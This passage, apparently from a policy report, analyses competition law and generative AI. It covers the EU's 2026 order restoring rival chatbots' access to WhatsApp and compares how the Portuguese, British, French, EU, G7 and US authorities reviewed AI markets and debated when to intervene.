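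Businesses can use an API to exchange messages with WhatsApp users, and AI companies had used it to offer their assistants inside the app. Teresa Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, named ChatGPT and Perplexity among these assistants, along with smaller services such as Luzia and Poke. On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced a policy banning rival general-purpose assistants. After the ban took effect in January 2026, Meta AI was the only such assistant left on WhatsApp.

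In December 2025 the Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban, and the European Commission opened its own investigation covering the rest of the European Economic Area. Meta offered in March 2026 to readmit rivals for a fee, but the Commission announced in *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures* that it still intended to restore the earlier conditions. The Commission considered the fee equivalent in effect to the ban, according to the law firm Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026).

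On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp. It found that Meta's conduct "at first sight" infringed competition rules and threatened serious and irreparable harm (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform* reported the Commission's provisional view that WhatsApp had made Meta dominant in consumer communication apps since at least January 2023.

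Meta had a clear incentive to exclude rivals. Under the earlier conditions, businesses paid nothing for service messages, which they use to answer WhatsApp users. Meta therefore gave up little revenue by banning other assistants, and by the reasoning of the cloud example, even a few users switching to Meta AI would have made the ban worthwhile. Meta said instead that the assistants put technical pressure on its systems, and it argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp. The Commission rejected both arguments, as well as the claim that the fee restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

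Meta's argument that rivals do not need WhatsApp is the more serious of the two. ChatGPT had become famous through its own website and app, and OpenAI would have survived without WhatsApp, but a small service such as Luzia may depend on it much more. Recent case law also weakens the argument. A refusal to share infrastructure traditionally counted as an abuse only if rivals could not do without it. In February 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto, the Court of Justice held that this condition does not apply to a platform that its owner developed for others to use as well. According to *Meta*, a report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, the Commission put WhatsApp's business interface in that category because Meta had developed it for third parties and previously opened it to them. The same reasoning might one day help a company whose supplier closes a model API, if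 the supplier is dominant.

Meta said it would appeal. According to Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, Meta objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid service for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. Ribera replied that the fee was not economically sustainable for competitors, but gave no details, so it is hard to tell whether a lower fee would have been reasonable.

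The order came less than eight months after the new policy, which is very quick for an antitrust case. The Commission acted before establishing that Meta had broken the law, so if it eventually finds no abuse, Meta will have carried its rivals' messages free of charge for up to three years. *GenAI and Antitrust*, by Gilbert and Tremolada, two lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb, had argued for cautious enforcement because so much about the technology is uncertain. But waiting is also risky, because small assistants could disappear while the authority is still investigating, and a later fine would not bring them back.

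The Italian authority has closed its case without deciding whether the original integration of Meta AI was abusive. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported that the Commission extended its investigation to Italy in April 2026, which ended the Italian authority's power to apply Article 102 to the same conduct. The AdC is subject to the same rule, so its promise to intervene in Portugal is weaker when the Commission takes up a case first. The Commission's order lasts until June 2029 or the end of its investigation, which has no deadline.

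## What the paper asks for and how other authorities' reviews compare

The Autoridade da Concorrência (AdC) asked for very little in its 2023 paper. According to the OECD secretariat's summary, the AdC saw access to data, cloud computing or specialised hardware, and foundation models as crucial for competition. Neither that summary nor the AdC's slides presenting the paper includes a formal recommendation to firms or governments.

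These conditions don't define adequate access. The Lisbon company might be able to rent chips, license court judgments and buy access to a foundation model, but at prices too high for it to compete. The secretariat was slightly more specific about foundation models in its own note. If they became very hard to train, it wanted other companies to have access on reasonable terms, including price, quality and data policies. An authority would still have to decide what price is reasonable.

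The AdC's promise to intervene if the risks materialise also leaves open what it would do. The promise covers promoting competition as well as applying competition law in Portugal, so the AdC could keep it by publishing advice. Sometimes that would be its only option, because the risks could materialise without anyone breaking the law. For instance, if training costs rose until only two developers remained, companies that build on their models would probably get worse terms, but the AdC could not fine the developers just for being the only two left.

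Portugal's delegate presented the paper at an OECD hearing in June 2024. According to the OECD's *Summary of the Hearing on Artificial intelligence, data and competition* (2025), the delegate called for vigilant and proactive enforcement, but also wanted firms to experiment with new business models. The AdC became more specific only in its later short papers, where it suggested, for example, pay-as-you-go data licences.

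### The CMA's review

The CMA reached similar concerns by a different method. Before publishing *AI Foundation Models* on 18 September 2023, it consulted more than 70 developers, business users, consumer groups, academics and others, and collected information directly from them. (The OECD secretariat's note dates the report to May, which is when the review began.) The AdC's slides don't mention consulting firms.

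The CMA looked at how firms develop foundation models, how other markets use them and what consumers experience. For each level it described a range of outcomes, from healthy competition to a handful of firms charging unfair prices, and stressed that these were not forecasts. It thought that competition among developers would depend on four things:

- whether developers come to need proprietary data;
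- whether models have to keep growing and using more computing power;
- whether large technology companies and first movers have an advantage;
- whether competitive open models remain available.

The AdC's six determinants cover many of the same issues, but the CMA's questions are easier to check against later events. The CMA's report also contains more market evidence. Developers told the CMA that freely available data might run out, and some firms were already training models on academic journals and image libraries. The CMA cited an estimate that developers had released about 160 foundation models since 2018, though not all were in use. It also examined what "open" meant in practice. Meta let most businesses use its Llama 2 model for free, but required an additional licence for any service with more than 700 million monthly users, a condition that could exclude its largest rivals.

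The CMA's *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers* set out seven principles. The CMA wanted developers to have ongoing access to inputs, a diversity of open and closed business models, enough choice for businesses, and the flexibility to switch between models or use several. It also asked for fair dealing, transparency about what models cannot do, and accountability of developers and deployers for what they provide to consumers. By the June 2024 hearing, it had merged switching into choice, leaving six principles.

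Some of the principles overlap with existing law, but they are not law themselves. A dominant firm that ties two products together may already be breaking competition law, even without the principle of fair dealing. But no competition rule requires an industry to maintain a mix of open and closed models. The principles of transparency and accountability come from the CMA's other role, consumer protection, which also led it to consider false information and AI-enabled fraud.

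In April 2024 the CMA published an update with a much sharper tone. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said that it had begun the work out of curiosity and now had "real concerns". It had counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, and it identified three linked risks:

- firms that control critical inputs may restrict access to protect themselves from competition;
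- powerful firms may use their positions in consumer or business markets to distort the choice of AI services;
- partnerships between key players may strengthen existing market power.

The risks are linked. Suppose a cloud provider that also sells office software invests in a model developer. The developer rents the provider's chips, and the provider builds the developer's model into its software. The provider then has a reason to give rival developers worse access to chips and to make its partner's model the default for its customers. The developer has less reason to launch its own office software. An authority that dealt only with the default would leave rivals with worse access to chips and the developer with less reason to compete with the provider.

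The first two risks closely resemble risks in the AdC's paper, but the AdC's lists contain nothing like the third. The paper's earlier date only partly explains this, because the CMA had already discussed Google's and Microsoft's investments in Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2023 and promised to monitor them. The figure of 90 is not itself evidence of harm, and the CMA accepted that partnerships can help competition.

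### France, the Commission, the G7 and the United States

France's Autorité de la concurrence opened its inquiry in February 2024, held a public consultation and issued an opinion on 28 June. It concentrated on the early stages of the supply chain, including chips, cloud services, data and skilled staff. One of its concerns was cloud credits, which are free or discounted computing that providers give to start-ups. A start-up that receives €100,000 of credits can begin work without raising that money, but it will probably write its software for the provider's systems. When the credits run out, it has to pay the full price or pay to move to another provider.

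The French opinion went furthest in proposing changes, with ten recommendations. Several concerned the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that imposes obligations in advance on very large platforms it calls gatekeepers. The French authority asked the European Commission to consider applying the DMA to cloud services that offer access to other firms' AI models. It also recommended that companies disclose more about their minority stakes when they notify mergers, and that private developers be able to use public supercomputers for a fee. The AdC showed a similar interest in public computing a year and a half later.

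France's authority was also the first of these to punish conduct connected with generative AI. Early in 2024 it fined Google €250 million for breaking four of seven commitments the company had made in a dispute with news publishers. One breach involved Bard, the chatbot now called Gemini. Google had used publishers' content to train the underlying model without telling them or giving them a technical means of opting out. The case shows that older commitments can apply to new products, though the authority did not find that Google had abused a dominant position in AI.

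The European Commission published a policy brief in September 2024, after a call for contributions in January and a workshop in June. At the OECD hearing, its delegate had worried about bottlenecks in critical inputs and in access to consumers, and about "killer" acquisitions, in which a large firm buys a young rival to discontinue the rival's product. The delegate also said that a partnership between a large firm and a small one may give the small firm the money and computing power to compete, whereas two major players that cooperate may stop competing with each other. The Commission intended to rely mainly on its existing powers.

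In October 2024 the competition authorities of the G7 countries produced a joint discussion paper. It shows which concerns several authorities share, but it had to be general enough for seven countries and the Commission to agree on. Portugal is not a G7 member, so its paper reached authorities outside the EU mainly through bodies such as the OECD.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chose a much narrower subject and obtained better evidence. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information, using its power to conduct studies under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. Its staff reported in January 2025 on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partner's cloud services. If a cloud provider invests $1 billion on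 condition that the developer spends $600 million of it on the provider's chips, a rival cloud provider can compete for only the remaining $400 million. The staff also noted that the cloud partners could gain access to sensitive technical and business information unavailable to other firms.

| Authority and date | Legal form | Evidence gathered | Stages covered | Main risks | Remedies proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
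| AdC, November 2023 | Issues paper | Lessons from earlier digital markets | Development and deployment | Leveraging; restricted access to models and data | No formal recommendations in its slides |
| CMA, September 2023 and April 2024 | Initial review and update | More than 70 stakeholders | Models, their uses, consumers | Control of inputs and of access to customers; partnerships | Principles; closer merger review |
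| France, June 2024 | Advisory opinion | Public consultation and hearing | Mainly inputs and model development | Dependence on chips and cloud; exclusive data deals; minority stakes | Ten recommendations |
| European Commission, September 2024 | Policy brief | Call for contributions; workshop | Inputs through to consumer access | Bottlenecks; tying; acquisitions of young rivals | Mainly existing powers |
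| G7, October 2024 | Joint discussion paper | Members' own work | Whole chain | Concentrated inputs; partnerships | Cooperation and shared principles |
| FTC, January 2025 | Staff report | Compulsory orders to five companies | Cloud and developer partnerships | Lock-in; access to inputs and sensitive information | None |

The evidence matters most for partnerships, because their terms are usually confidential. An authority working from public sources can see that a cloud provider has invested in a developer, but not what the developer has promised in return. The AdC would have found it much harder than the FTC to obtain the contracts between American cloud companies and developers. It could more easily have asked Portuguese companies that buy access to models whether they were already having trouble.

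The AdC needed little original evidence to issue a general warning. It would have needed more to recommend a change in the law, which would have imposed costs on firms whether or not the risks materialised. France's competition authority consulted the industry before making its recommendations. The FTC's staff had the contracts themselves and still proposed no new rules, so better evidence does not necessarily lead an authority to recommend more intervention.

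### The dispute over when to intervene

In its submission to the June 2024 hearing, reproduced by the OECD, the business group BIAC argued that generative AI was growing fast and attracting many new entrants, which might be a reason not to intervene early. It said that premature or disproportionate action could harm innovation, and that uncertainty about merger rules could discourage investment. BIAC believed existing competition law was flexible enough to deal with any genuine problem, and it quoted the CMA's warning that burdensome regulation can become a barrier to competition. Some of its members, however, wanted merger control to cover more purchases of small, promising firms.

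The OECD secretariat shared some of this caution. It called the risks speculative and thought it too early to judge how realistic they were. Generative AI also seemed to have weaker network effects and less certain economies of scale than the digital markets that one or two firms had come to dominate. The secretariat listed several drawbacks of intervention: firms have to answer requests for information, investors may hesitate during an inquiry, and small companies find new obligations harder to meet than large ones do. Even so, it considered the technology too important for authorities to ignore.

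The OECD secretariat concluded in its *Executive Summary of the Hearing on Artificial intelligence, data and competition* (2025) that the market appeared largely competitive and that it was too early to say whether authorities needed new tools. Delegates broadly agreed on monitoring. *The Generative AI Challenges for Competition Authorities* (2024) likewise favours monitoring first and enforcement only when there is good reason.

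Several authorities replied that they had acted too late in earlier digital markets. Cardell said that the CMA was determined to apply "the lessons of history" after a decade in which a few platforms had taken most of the market. The US delegation told the hearing that correcting competition problems afterwards is burdensome, costly and imperfect, and that a modest, timely intervention can avoid a much larger one later. The UK delegation rejected a "wait and see approach". The French Autorité de la concurrence's *Competition & AI* makes the strongest version of this argument, that it is too late to act once a market has tipped towards a dominant firm.

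Much of this disagreement is about how well a late remedy works. As an invented example, suppose that an early rule costs firms €50 million and would prevent €300 million of harm if a dominant firm were otherwise going to emerge. If no such firm would have emerged, the €50 million is wasted. Alternatively, the authority can wait, and impose the rule at the same cost only if a firm becomes dominant. With p as the probability that this happens and L as the harm that a late rule can still prevent, the expected benefits in millions of euros are:

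acting early: 300p − 50

waiting: p × (L − 50)

If the harm a late rule can prevent (L) is only €100 million, acting early is better when p is above 20 percent; if L is €250 million, p must be above 50 percent. Two authorities that agree on p can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to act early. The American and French authorities were in effect arguing that L is low, while BIAC was arguing that it is high when it told the hearing that no authority had ever lacked adequate tools to make a necessary intervention.

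The example leaves out the possibility that an early rule is badly designed. In 2023 an authority might have written detailed rules for access to training data and then seen developers turn to synthetic data. Waiting would have given it better information. Yong Lim, a law professor at Seoul National University, warned the hearing that changes in the technology could easily prove predictions wrong, and that a firm's present dominance does not guarantee that it will stay dominant. He added that he was not recommending a passive approach.

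The case for waiting also depends on the kind of risk. Authorities may already have found that a large platform is dominant in its original market, so they can act fairly quickly if it uses that position to favour its own AI. In the WhatsApp case, the Commission acted within eight months. The secretariat expected that establishing dominance in AI itself would take much longer, because market shares in a young industry change too fast. Late action is therefore more likely to work against a platform that favours its own AI than against a developer that gradually becomes the only good supplier of models.

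Some proposals at the hearing would have cost much less than new rules. Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, suggested that authorities use software to track changes in API terms and conditions. This would help with the AdC's later concern about developers that open their models and then close them. The AdC could learn of a new restriction the day it appeared, instead of waiting for a company to complain. Greece doubted that cases under Article 102 could be timely or effective, and proposed a limited system for notifying authorities of partnerships. It also suggested comfort letters, in which an authority tells a firm that it sees no reason to act. These might address BIAC's complaint about legal uncertainty.

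### What the authorities have done since

The CMA has moved from general principles to particular companies. In July 2025 it completed an investigation of cloud services, which ended with a recommendation that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status". Under a 2024 law, the CMA can set conduct rules for firms with this status. The AdC cited the investigation in its December 2025 note to the OECD as evidence that customers have limited choice. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google the status in general search. The designation covers the AI-generated summaries in Google's search results, but not its Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their content out of those summaries.

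The CMA's political position had become more difficult in the meantime. In January 2025 the UK government, which wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's British business. The change was greater in the United States, where the delegation that defended early intervention had represented the previous administration. A year later, in July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC investigations begun under that administration, to ensure that they did not unduly burden AI innovation.

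The European Commission has become more active. In November 2025 it began to examine whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should fall under the DMA, which is close to what the French authority had recommended. In December it opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI, in addition to the one into WhatsApp. The French authority published a study of AI's energy use the same month. It had earlier told the OECD hearing that technology firms might expand into energy markets.

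In its February 2026 paper on chips, the AdC said that transparent and non-discriminatory access conditions are essential, MLex reported. It also warned about strategic partnerships, as the CMA had in 2024.
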